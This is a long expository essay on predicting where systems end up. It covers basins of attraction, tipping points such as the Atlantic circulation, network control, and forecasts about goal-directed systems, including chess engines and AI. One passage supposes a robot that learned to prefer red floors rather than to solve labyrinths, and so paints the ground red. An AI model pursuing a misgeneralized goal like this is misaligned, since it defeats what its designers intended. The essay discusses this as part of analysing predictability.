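Basin stability also ignores how a system behaves before it returns to its attractor. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* objects that this temporary behaviour can matter just as much in real systems. For example, a power grid would count as stable if it returned to normal, even if its transformers burned out first. Other versions of the measure deal with some of these problems. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) estimates the chance that a system stays in its basin until a given time under repeated shocks. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) extends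 the sampling method to systems with random dynamics, where each starting state has only a probability of returning.

### How much a better measurement helps

A basin's share tells a forecaster what to expect from a random start. Someone who can measure the actual start should be able to do better, and Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) worked out how much better. Let ε be the measurement error and f(ε) the fraction of starts whose endpoint is uncertain because of it. For small errors,

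f(ε) ∝ ε^α,

where α is the *uncertainty exponent*. To make the uncertain fraction ten times smaller, the forecaster must make the error smaller by a factor of 10^(1/α).

If the marble's starting position is measured with an error of up to ε, its outcome is uncertain when it starts within ε of the boundary. In the range from −2 to 2, that is a fraction 2ε/4 of all starting positions, so an error of 0.1 leaves 5% of them uncertain and an error of 0.01 leaves 0.5%. The uncertain fraction is proportional to ε raised to an exponent of 1, so a measurement ten times as precise makes that fraction ten times smaller.

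The exponent is below 1 if the boundary is *fractal*, meaning it shows new detail at every magnification. The two basins then interleave in ever finer strips, so even with a smaller error, many starts are still close to a strip of the other basin. For Sommerer's driven particle, α is 0.85, so cutting the fraction of uncertain starts tenfold requires an error 15 times smaller. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems.

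The required precision can be much higher. Lamb and Le (2025), in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, simulated two electrically connected model neurons. Neither is chaotic alone, but together they have a chaotic attractor and a periodic one. From 10,000 random starts, Lamb and Le estimated basin stabilities of 0.824 for chaos and 0.178 for the periodic pattern (calculated separately, so they don't add up to exactly 1). They found an uncertainty exponent of 0.182, and calculated that reducing uncertainty about the outcome tenfold requires measuring the start with an error 10^5.6, or about 400,000, times smaller. The exact factor is uncertain, since the rounded exponent gives 10^5.5 and a second method gave an exponent of 0.176, which implies 10^5.7, but no laboratory could easily improve its instruments by anything close to that. A forecaster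 who knows nothing about the start can predict chaos and be right about 82% of the time, but would have to measure the start extremely well to do much better.

The odds of reaching each attractor can be estimated reliably even when forecasts for individual starts fail. Schultz and colleagues showed this with a friction-damped pendulum driven by a periodic force, which has four main limit cycles. They ran the same 50 starts with calculations carried to different numbers of decimal places, and some ended on a different cycle when the precision changed. They also used 1,000 starts to estimate each cycle's basin stability, the share of starts that lead to it. Most of these estimates stayed within one standard error as the precision changed.

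#### Riddled basins

In a *riddled basin*, however, every neighbourhood of every point contains points that lead to another attractor. The uncertainty exponent is then 0, so a more precise measurement doesn't reduce the uncertain fraction. Schultz and colleagues tested a system with three basins mixed together in this way, and their estimates of the basin sizes changed by up to 50% depending on the precision of the calculation.

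The mathematician James Alexander came across riddled basins when a computer program showed two attractors that seemed to cross. He and his collaborators then proved that the basins were riddled. Sommerer recalls that others suspected the result came from a peculiarity of Alexander's formula, which was not smooth in the way the laws of mechanics usually are. In 1993 Sommerer and Edward Ott found riddled basins for a particle moving in two dimensions over a smooth landscape, subject to friction and a regular outside force.

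Even then, a forecaster may be able to identify some safe starting states. *Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (Saha and Feudel, 2017) studies two linked model neurons that can settle into a pattern with rare, irregular large spikes. In some regions of starting states, called pure, every state leads to a resting state without such spikes. In the mixed regions, the tiniest change in the starting state can decide whether the spikes continue. Someone who wants to avoid the spikes can start the system well inside a pure region, even if they can't predict anything about the mixed ones.

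#### Basin entropy

Basin stability cannot distinguish two neat regions from a fine mixture. Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016), in *Basin entropy*, compare four systems in which each of two attractors has exactly half of the starts, although predicting the endpoint is much harder in some than in others. To measure the difference, they divide the space of starts into small boxes. If a fraction pⱼ of the starts in a box leads to attractor j, the entropy of that box is

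Σ pⱼ ln(1/pⱼ).

*Basin entropy* is the average entropy of all the boxes. It is 0 if each box leads to only one attractor, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if two attractors share every box equally.

If we divide the range from −2 to 2 into forty boxes for the marble at h = 0.2, only one box contains the boundary, and the basin entropy is 0.008. If the same 55% of starts led to the right but were mixed evenly through every box, the entropy would be 0.69. The result depends on the size of the boxes, which should match the forecaster's actual measurement error.

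Basin entropy can also separate systems that share the same uncertainty exponent. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022) compares two riddled systems, both with an exponent of 0. One has a basin entropy of about 0.4, the value that an 86-to-14 split in every box would produce, so a forecaster could still guess well. The other has an entropy of almost ln 2, so a guess is barely better than a coin toss.

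Random disturbances can make a system's endpoint unpredictable even when its starting state is known exactly. In *Final state sensitivity in noisy chaotic scattering*, Nieto, Seoane and Sanjuán (2021) simulated a particle moving through a simple model of a galaxy with three exits, and added weak noise. When they launched the particle repeatedly from exactly the same state, it left by different exits, after 19 to 116 units of time. In such a system, a forecaster can at best give a probability for each exit.

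### How a system tips

The marble at −0.88 can reach the other dip in several ways. A sudden shove that moves it more than 0.67 to the right would carry it over the boundary. A series of small random shocks might eventually do the same. The steady push h could also grow until the left dip disappears, which happens when h reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. This value is called a *tipping point*.

| h | Left attractor | Boundary | Share of starts from −2 to 2 that end on the right | Time for a small disturbance at the left attractor to halve |
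|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 55% | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 58% | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 0.39 | none | none | 100% | none |

The share of starts that end on the right grows slowly and then jumps from about 64% to 100%. An analyst extrapolating from the first few rows would not foresee the jump. The distance from the attractor to the boundary is more informative, because it shrinks from 1 to 0.11 as h rises from 0 to 0.38.

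Once the marble has moved to the right, reducing h to 0.2 does not bring it back, because the right dip still exists. It would return only if h fell below −0.385. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*, and it means that undoing the cause of a tipping event may not undo the event.

Random shocks can tip a system while h is still well below 0.385. Suppose small independent shocks hit the marble continuously, and without the track they would move it by about 0.2 in one unit of time. A standard approximation by the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives an average wait of about 1.2 million time units for a crossing from left to right at h = 0, but only about 350 at h = 0.2. Someone forecasting the next thousand time units could therefore treat the left dip as an endpoint at h = 0, but not at h = 0.2.

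### Early warnings and false alarms

Near the tipping point the marble takes longer to recover from a disturbance. If it is a small distance y from an attractor at x, then

dy/dt ≈ −ry, where r = 3x² − 1.

At h = 0 the left attractor is at −1 and r is 2. As h rises, the attractor and the boundary move towards each other, and the track between them becomes flatter. They meet at x = −0.577, where r is zero and nothing pulls the marble back. Scientists call this fall in r *critical slowing down*.

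Researchers often can't disturb a natural system on purpose, so they look for slow recovery in its ordinary fluctuations. If random shocks of constant strength σ hit the system, the *variance* of its state (the spread of the fluctuations) is about σ²/(2r). The *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely the state resembles the state a time τ earlier, is about e^(−rτ). Both grow as r falls, because the system has recovered less from one shock before the next arrives. As h goes from 0 to 0.3, the variance at the marble's left attractor grows by a factor of 2.3, and the autocorrelation over one time unit rises from 0.14 to 0.42.

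These indicators can also rise for other reasons. If the shocks become 1.4 times as strong, the variance doubles without any change in r. If the shocks become more persistent, for example because weather patterns last longer, the autocorrelation rises. A change in instruments can affect both. Even a real fall in r doesn't prove that a tipping point is near. In the equation dx/dt = −rx, the system recovers more slowly as r shrinks, but while r stays positive there is only one attractor, so the system can't tip into another.

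The indicators can also miss a tipping point. Menck and colleagues describe a simple model of the Amazon, where trees return water to the air and so help to maintain their own rainfall. Let C be the share of land that forest covers, g its growth rate and d its death rate. Above a critical cover,

dC/dt = gC(1 − C) − dC,

and below it the trees only die. The forest state is C = 1 − d/g, and it recovers from small losses at the rate g − d. Drier conditions raise the critical cover but don't change this rate. With g = 1 and d = 0.2, for example, the forest settles at 80% cover. If the critical cover rises from 30% to 70%, the forest recovers from small losses exactly as fast as before, but clearing 15% of the land would now be enough to turn all of it into savanna. Its basin has shrunk without any slowing down to warn anyone.

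### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The best-known attempt to use such indicators to predict the date of a tipping point concerns the *Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. This system of currents carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The northward flow supplies salt that helps the water become dense enough to sink, so the circulation partly maintains itself. Extra fresh water from rain and melting ice dilutes the salt, which weakens the flow and reduces the salt supply further. In simple models this feedback produces two attractors, one with a strong circulation and the other with a collapsed circulation. The fresh water input corresponds to h.

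Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen therefore used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for its strength, after subtracting an allowance for global warming. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, and then went beyond a warning to estimate a date. Near the point where the marble's left dip vanishes, its equation is approximately

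dx/dt = (h − 0.385) + 1.73(x + 0.577)².

The Ditlevsens fitted an equation of this form, with random noise, to the temperatures. They assumed that the controlling condition had been moving steadily towards the tipping point since the 1920s and would continue to. Their central estimate for the collapse was 2057, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

That interval covers the statistical uncertainty if the assumptions are right. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) questioned whether one simple equation and a steady trend can represent the ocean's approach to a tipping point, and whether temperatures in one region represent the whole circulation. They also noted that ships recorded fewer temperatures in the nineteenth century, so the way researchers fill the gaps can affect the variance and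 autocorrelation. When they repeated the calculation with other temperature records and other stand-ins for the circulation, the estimated tipping date ranged from 2050 to 8065. The method therefore cannot date a collapse from the available records, although these results don't show that the circulation is safe.

More recent work has simulated the ocean's physics. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) slowly added fresh water to the Atlantic in a global climate model until the circulation collapsed. In the simulation, the transport of fresh water at the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum about 25 years before the collapse. They proposed this minimum as a physical warning sign. They also found that the real transport was moving in the direction of a collapse, but did not estimate a date.

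Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict about the endpoint. Baker and colleagues simulated extreme greenhouse warming or large additions of fresh water in 34 climate models, and the circulation weakened but continued. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and some of it still had to sink in the Atlantic. Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that ran well beyond 2100. In all nine high-emission simulations, the northern part of the circulation shut down, leaving a weak and shallow flow. The conflict is partly due to the time horizon and partly due to the coarse-graining, because a weak remaining flow can count as either a surviving circulation or a collapsed one.

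### Transients that outlast the question

An attractor is where a system ends up, which may not matter if the system takes too long to get there. Its behaviour before then is called a *transient*. Just beyond the tipping point, the marble has only one attractor, on the right, but the track is still almost flat where the left dip used to be. A marble that starts on the left takes about 30 time units to get past this stretch at h = 0.39, and about 70 at h = 0.386. Someone who watched it for ten units would probably conclude that it had settled there, and for a decision that concerns only those ten units, this would be a good approximation.

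Lamb and Le's simulated neurons are an extreme case. Each model neuron has a recovery variable that rises by at most about 0.172 per step while the neuron is silent. From one starting state they tried, this variable first dropped to about −2.4 × 10²⁸, so the system would then need about 10²⁹ steps to reach either attractor. The equations still determine which attractor it will reach, but no simulation could run that long. Lamb and Le note that such large starting values are unrealistic for a biological neuron.

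Long transients also make basins harder to measure, because an analyst has to stop each simulation at some point. When Lamb and Le sampled starting points from a much wider region, they had to reject up to 78% of them, mostly because the trajectories had not settled in time. Their basin shares for that region therefore describe only the starting points whose trajectories settled quickly. In Saha and Feudel's system, a trajectory that will end in a resting state can first spend a long time producing the same irregular spikes as the chaotic attractor. Observers who see only this stretch can't tell whether the spikes will stop.

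### Steering a network without its equations

When people can partly control a system, they may want to choose its attractor as well as predict it. For some networks, they can choose it using a diagram of which parts influence which others, without knowing the equations.

Suppose three genes form a loop in which A activates B, B activates C, and C activates A. All three product levels decay without activation, and the loop has two attractors, "all on" and "all off". An experimenter can switch the loop on by holding A at its "all on" level. B then settles at its own "all on" level, and C does the same. When the experimenter releases A, C is already active enough to keep A on. The experimenter needs to know A's "all on" level, but not how strongly or quickly any gene acts on the next.

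This works because holding A breaks the only loop. A *feedback vertex set* is a group of nodes whose removal leaves a network without any loops of influence. In *Dynamics and Control at Feedback Vertex Sets*, a pair of papers from 2013, Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues proved that if two histories of a network agree at these nodes from some time on, they eventually agree everywhere. So if an experimenter forces these nodes to behave as they do on a chosen attractor, the rest of the network will approach it too. For a limit cycle, the experimenter must make the nodes repeat the right sequence of values rather than hold them at a constant level.

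*Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (Zañudo, Yang and Albert, 2017) extended the method to networks with outside inputs, such as a chemical signal that reaches a cell. The experimenter has to set these inputs as well, because nothing inside the network determines them. The wiring diagram gives a set of nodes to control that works for every equation the theory allows, but someone who knows the actual equation may need fewer. In particular models of gene networks, the paper found that controlling only some of that set was enough.

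Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) applied the method in living sea squirt embryos, to a network of 92 factors that determines which tissues form. Five of the factors formed a feedback vertex set. By controlling these five, the researchers reproduced the gene activity of six of the seven tissues they studied.

The experimenter still needs to know a lot. The diagram has to be complete, because a missing link could close a loop that nobody is controlling. The theory requires each node to settle at a single level when its inputs are constant. A node that activates itself may not, so it counts as a loop of its own. The target attractor has to exist already, and someone must have measured the values of the controlled nodes on it, for instance in cells that are already of the desired type. The experimenter must then hold all of these nodes at those values for long enough, a duration that can't be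 determined from the diagram. In a densely connected network, the experimenter may have to control nearly every node. If each of 100 nodes influences all the others, breaking every loop means controlling at least 99 of them.

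## Predicting what a goal-directed system will bring about

An experimenter who switches on a loop of genes by holding one of them at a chosen level can predict the endpoint because they chose it. A visitor who knows no genetics could make the same prediction if they knew which endpoint the experimenter wants and that the method has worked before. People rely on this kind of prediction when they board a bus or call a plumber.

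### Kasparov and the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay available on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that Kasparov would beat a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G, in an imagined chess game. He could predict a move only by looking for a good one with his own limited skill, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov was the better player didn't change his forecasts of single moves, only the probability he gave to the game ending in any position where Kasparov has won.

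In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, he doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. He still expects to arrive at the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and made completely different turns.

Unlike a pendulum's energy, which falls all the way to the endpoint, the distance to the airport may rise for a while, because the friend may first drive away from it to reach a motorway. The passenger also has no formula for the whole journey and can predict only its end. By contrast, if someone turns a coin over every minute, a simple rule gives the face it shows after any number of minutes.

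### What the forecast assumes

According to Yudkowsky, the passenger has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the city. The passenger must also assume that the roads, other people and the rest of the environment allow the trip, and that no opponent or obstacle is strong enough to prevent it.

A mistake about a system's aim can reverse the forecast. Suppose the friend has planned a surprise party and wants the passenger to miss the flight. Good driving then makes arrival at the airport less likely. Similarly, a chess champion who wants to lose to cheer up a child will do so more reliably than a beginner, who might win by accident.

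If the friend wants to help but moved to the city yesterday and has no map, the forecast is less reliable. The car may still arrive, but the passenger should leave more time and watch the road signs.

Skill doesn't help if the flight leaves in ten minutes and the airport is an hour away. Luck can also make skill a weaker predictor of results. *Playing in the dark*, an essay that compares shaping history to playing poker, puts a strong professional's edge over a competent player at about 5% of the money wagered. Suppose, for simplicity, that the professional makes equal bets at even odds and wins each with probability 0.525. The professional then has about a 66% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and about a 94% chance after 1,000. With an edge this small, knowing the player's aim and ability makes the winner fairly predictable only in the longer contest.

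An opponent can have the same effect. The chess engine Stockfish will beat any amateur, but "Stockfish will win" is a poor forecast if it plays a copy of itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, the vast majority of games between engines end in draws, as do most correspondence games in which the players are allowed to use computers.

A passenger who gives each of the four assumptions a 5% chance of being false can be at least 80% sure that all four are true, even if the failures are correlated. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being false, that minimum drops to 20%.

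### Why a strong player's moves differ from random ones

*Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong article, describes being less sure of a system's exact actions but more sure of their result. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play equally well by making that move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its moves unaided, even as they become more confident that it will win.

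The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose there are 20 legal moves, and a forecaster who has no idea what Deep Blue will do gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random with these probabilities. The forecaster has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. These expectations seem incompatible, because the moves determine the result.

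For example, in a small city, a driver leaving the friend's house reaches three junctions in a row and turns left or right at each, so the trip can end at any of eight places. One of them is the airport, but the passenger doesn't know which. One driver knows where the airport is and goes there, while another tosses a coin at every junction.

| The passenger's probability of | Driver who knows the way | Driver who tosses a coin |
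|---|---|---|
| a left turn at the next junction | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| any particular sequence of three turns | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| arriving at the airport | 1 | 1/8 |

Unlike the coin's results, the informed driver's turns depend on where the airport is. A list of probabilities for the turns leaves out that connection. In chess, both players can see the whole board, and the rules determine which moves lead to a win. But people can't work out all the consequences of the rules, so they don't know the winning moves, just as the passenger doesn't know where the airport is. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains forecasts about Stockfish in this way. A surprising move by a stronger player is evidence that the weaker player missed some consequence of the rules.

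An observer should therefore mostly conclude that an odd move by Deep Blue is better than it looks. If RandomBlue makes an odd move, the observer should instead conclude that chance picked a bad move and that the game will end sooner.

In practice, observers are rarely certain how able a player is. Suppose the passenger is 95% sure that the driver knows the way and otherwise thinks the driver is guessing. A half-seen sign makes the passenger 90% sure that the airport is to the right, but the driver turns left. An informed driver would do this with probability 0.1 and a guessing driver with probability 0.5. The probability that the driver knows the way is now

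0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79.

The passenger should now think it more likely that the airport is on the left, but also more likely that the driver is lost. A passenger who takes every strange turn as a sign of hidden skill will realize too late when a driver is lost.

Being hard to predict is not by itself evidence of ability. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system might surprise humans by searching among options they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall. An able player can also be easy to predict in a simple game. Many people know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so nobody can surprise them by playing it better.

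### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players measure ability with ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.99, but the weaker player still sometimes wins. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) shows a game in which Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat Andrey Esipenko, an elite grandmaster.

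A human almost always loses to a modern engine on equal terms, so those games show little about how much ability the forecast requires. Games at odds, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, are more informative. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports results from before and after the developers of the engine Leela trained a version for such games. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had played without one of its knights in three matches against grandmasters, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10. The version of Leela trained for odds games then won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 at the same handicap in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

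The table combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Human opponents | Missing piece | Type of game | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | knight | fast | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | knight | fast | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
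| World top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714, 2025 | rook | blitz, mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166, November 2025 | rook | slow, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but Leela received its special training between the two matches. A forecaster who relied on the March result would have predicted the wrong winner for the match nine months later.

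The opponent's thinking time matters as much. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points from 31 games. By the rating formula, a score of 71% corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela played at a rating of about 2321. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, thinks the young players in Jerusalem were probably stronger than their ratings, and estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela. In slow games against the top-50 grandmasters, the formula gives Leela an expected score of 9% if it plays at 2321 and 14% if it plays at 2400. In blitz, Leela scored 75% against such players while missing the same piece.

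Knight odds show the same pattern. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated much lower, at 2473, played eight slow games at the same odds in January 2025. According to a message quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, he led 4 to 3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match.

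In blitz, the engine can give up even more material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong outscored the engine overall, 20 points to 14.

Leela wins from these positions because its opponents make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero reports that the engine keeps the position complicated until the human overlooks something. According to Stockfish's analysis of the Jerusalem games, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with accuracies as high as 92%. An opponent who made no such mistakes would win with the extra rook. So the forecast "Leela will win" depends on how well this opponent can play in the time available,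 as well as on Leela's ability.

### Flint's optimizing systems

One can also treat the driver, the car and the city as a single system and ask which states it tends to reach. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move to a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A system can meet this definition without having wishes or plans.

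His first example is a short computer program that calculates the square root of 2. The program stores a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. The basin doesn't include every number the computer can store, though Flint treats them all as possible starts. From −1 the program settles at −1.414, and from 30 the numbers grow until the program fails. Even for a program of a few lines, one has to check where the basin ends.

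A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, though it won't reach the bottom if a wall blocks its way. Flint then adds a robot that can lift the ball over the wall and whose goal is to get it to the bottom. The system now withstands more kinds of disturbance, but it has a new weakness, which Flint calls *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point, while no similarly tiny change would make a ball roll uphill without the robot.

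If a room's thermostat is set to 20 degrees, a forecaster can predict the evening's temperature but not when the heater will switch on, which depends on the weather, the windows and the number of guests. If the heater can keep the room at most 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, the forecast fails on a night of −10 degrees, when the room will get no warmer than 15. The forecast can also fail because anyone can change the target by turning the dial.

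Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system because it can lose branches, or even its trunk, and still grow towards full size. No separate part of the tree optimizes the rest. The tree's final shape depends on what happens to it as it grows, so a forecaster can predict that it will reach full size but not where its branches will be.

A system drifting into disorder also ends in a predictable condition, but Flint excludes it or counts it as extremely weak because its target set contains nearly all the possible states. Suppose each of 100 gas molecules can be in the left or right half of a box, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements. About 96% of these have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left, so a gas that moves into this range has reached a target that includes almost every arrangement.

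Most of these systems eventually stop working, as when the heater runs out of fuel or the tree dies. Flint therefore suggests either assuming an outside source of power or stating how long the system has to keep moving towards its target.

#### Objections and replies

In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy objected that Flint had described what mathematicians already call an attractor. She considered the phrase about disturbances redundant, since a system that stays inside the basin will reach the target anyway. Flint acknowledges in the essay that the two concepts are very close. *Defining optimization*, a research page on the theory of agents, accepts that attractors are optimizers, but calls them boring and treats agents as more interesting. It also states that researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Because the concepts overlap, a forecaster who uses Flint's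 definition has to do the same work as in any attractor analysis.

Kosoy's more serious objection is that the definition leaves out learning. She describes an agent as something that can steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A driver who has memorized one route can get from home to the airport on a normal day, while a driver who can read maps and ask for directions can also get there from an unfamiliar hotel when the bridge is closed. Both are part of an optimizing system, but a passenger can rely on the second driver in places where nobody has tested them. Kosoy adds that without learning, the concept groups AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, even though these problems need very different solutions. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems, but Kosoy replies that he doesn't explain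 what distinguishes them.

She also prefers ranking states from better to worse over using a fixed target set, because some goals have no end point. In Flint's example of a person trying to make money, no bank balance counts as the final target.

Another difficulty is that calling a set of states "small" requires a way to measure it. Consider a program that sets a stored number to zero. If the number has 8 binary digits, one state in 256 is the target. With 64 digits, the target is one state in about 18 billion billion, although setting the number to zero is no greater achievement. Adding irrelevant variables to the description can also enlarge the basin. A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the variables in advance and weighting states by how likely real disturbances are to produce them, much as Menck and colleagues suggested for basin stability. People who expect different disturbances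 may still disagree about how strongly a system optimizes.

Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions of an optimizer would include a bottle cap, because it keeps water in the bottle. Flint's emphasis on disturbances solves this problem. Flint replies that if someone moves a water molecule outside the bottle, the cap doesn't bring it back.

### Are abler systems more predictable or less?

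*If Anyone Builds It* claims that the smarter an AI is, the harder it becomes to predict exactly what it will do, but the easier it becomes to predict that it will get what it was aiming for. In a contest essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect instead that intelligence simply makes systems harder to predict. They argue that a system would not be very intelligent if a less intelligent one could easily predict its behaviour. They call this a paradox for AI safety, since people would have to predict a highly intelligent system's behaviour to know that it is safe.

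Their main argument assumes that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation (its weighing of reasons) with certainty before going through it. If a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a system's deliberation would lead to harm, the system could run the procedure on itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

But they accept that the argument does not rule out high-probability predictions, because people make these about themselves all the time. Someone can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about the menu. Certainty about a coarse outcome is also possible in small, closed cases. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly may have to work through the possibilities to find its next move, but a person can prove beforehand that it will never lose. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum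 reply that nobody has a reliable way to prove a margin of error for high-probability predictions about generally intelligent systems.

The two claims are compatible if they concern different levels of detail. As a chess engine improves, an amateur becomes worse at guessing its moves and better at guessing the winner. But greater ability makes an outcome easier to predict only if the system's aim determines that outcome. The amateur can't easily predict whether the engine will still have its queen at the end, even though the answer is only yes or no, because the engine will keep or give up the queen depending on which helps it win. Likewise, the passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport but not whether it will cross the river.

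### When the aim is unknown

Suppose the driver in the city with three junctions knows all eight places and can reach any of them, but the passenger doesn't know which one the driver wants. If all eight seem equally likely, the passenger's chance of ending up at the airport is 1/8, the same as with the driver who tosses a coin. Making the driver more skilful doesn't change this figure.

After the trip, someone could claim that the driver wanted to go wherever the car stopped. *Defining optimization* notes that one can describe any system this way. "The driver will get what the driver wants" would then be true of the coin-tosser as well, and would not rule out any destination.

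Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the reply that we don't need to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as long as we know the move brings it closer to winning. They object that this assumes we know the aim. If "rabbits want carrots" only means that rabbits tend to eat carrots, using it to predict what rabbits will eat is circular. We can avoid the circularity by inferring the aim from some occasions and predicting others, such as using a driver's past trips to predict the next one, but the forecast then depends on the new occasions being similar enough.

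One example of the danger is a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to solve labyrinths or to prefer red floors, and either goal would produce the same training record. If it prefers red floors and later gets access to red paint, it might cover the ground with it, and a more capable robot would do so more thoroughly.

An observer can sometimes learn something about a system without knowing its final aim. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. Such guesses assume that some means are useful for most aims, which is also one of the points disputed in the debate about AI catastrophe. To predict what a capable system with an unknown aim will bring about, a forecaster needs a separate argument about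 which aims it is likely to have or what most of them have in common.

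## Arguments from counting possibilities

Someone who doesn't know a system's aim can still list the aims it might have. If nearly all of them would lead to the same behavior, that behavior may seem safe to predict. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of this argument as drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so that we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Physicists rely on such arguments for some of their safest predictions. Two of the most disputed arguments about AI also take this form, but it is much less clear in those cases why the possibilities should count equally.

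### Tosses and molecules

The count for 100 gas molecules in the two halves of a box also applies to 100 coin tosses, with heads in place of "left". About 96% of all possible sequences contain between 40 and 60 heads. If the coin is fair and the tosses don't affect one another, every sequence is equally probable, so the chance of getting 40 to 60 heads is also about 96%.

Now suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time. The possible sequences are the same, and 96% of them still contain 40 to 60 heads, but the chance of getting one of these is now less than 4 in a million. Only about one in 25,000 sequences has at least 70 heads, yet the weighted coin produces one of them more than 99% of the time.

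A rule that fixes how much each possibility counts is called a *measure*. Counting every sequence once is one measure, and weighting each by its probability is another. The prediction depends on the measure, because the two agree for a fair coin but give very different results for the weighted one. The number of sequences still matters when each is weighted by its probability. The weighted coin's most probable single sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of about one in 5 billion. Any particular sequence with 80 heads is about a trillion times less probable, but there are so many of these sequences that their combined probability is 10%.

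*Statistical mechanics*, the branch of physics that explains the behaviour of matter by the statistics of its molecules, uses the same reasoning. A property is *typical* if nearly all the possible states have it. A few cubic centimetres of air contain about 10²⁰ molecules rather than 100, and in all but about one in 10⁸⁸ arrangements the share of molecules on the left is within a billionth of one half. Physicists therefore don't need to follow any molecule to expect a gas to spread evenly.

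Physicists also have a physical reason for their measure. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so they compare the volumes that sets of states fill in the space of all positions and momenta. The laws of mechanics preserve this volume as an isolated system evolves, so the motion can't squeeze most of the states into the tiny region where the gas is lopsided.

The count can still go wrong if it leaves something out. In a tall sealed column of air at an even temperature, the air about six kilometres up is half as dense as the air at the bottom. Counting only the molecules' possible positions would predict an even spread. Counting their possible velocities too, for a fixed total energy, gives the right answer, because a molecule higher up has more potential energy, which leaves less energy for motion and so fewer possible combinations of velocities.

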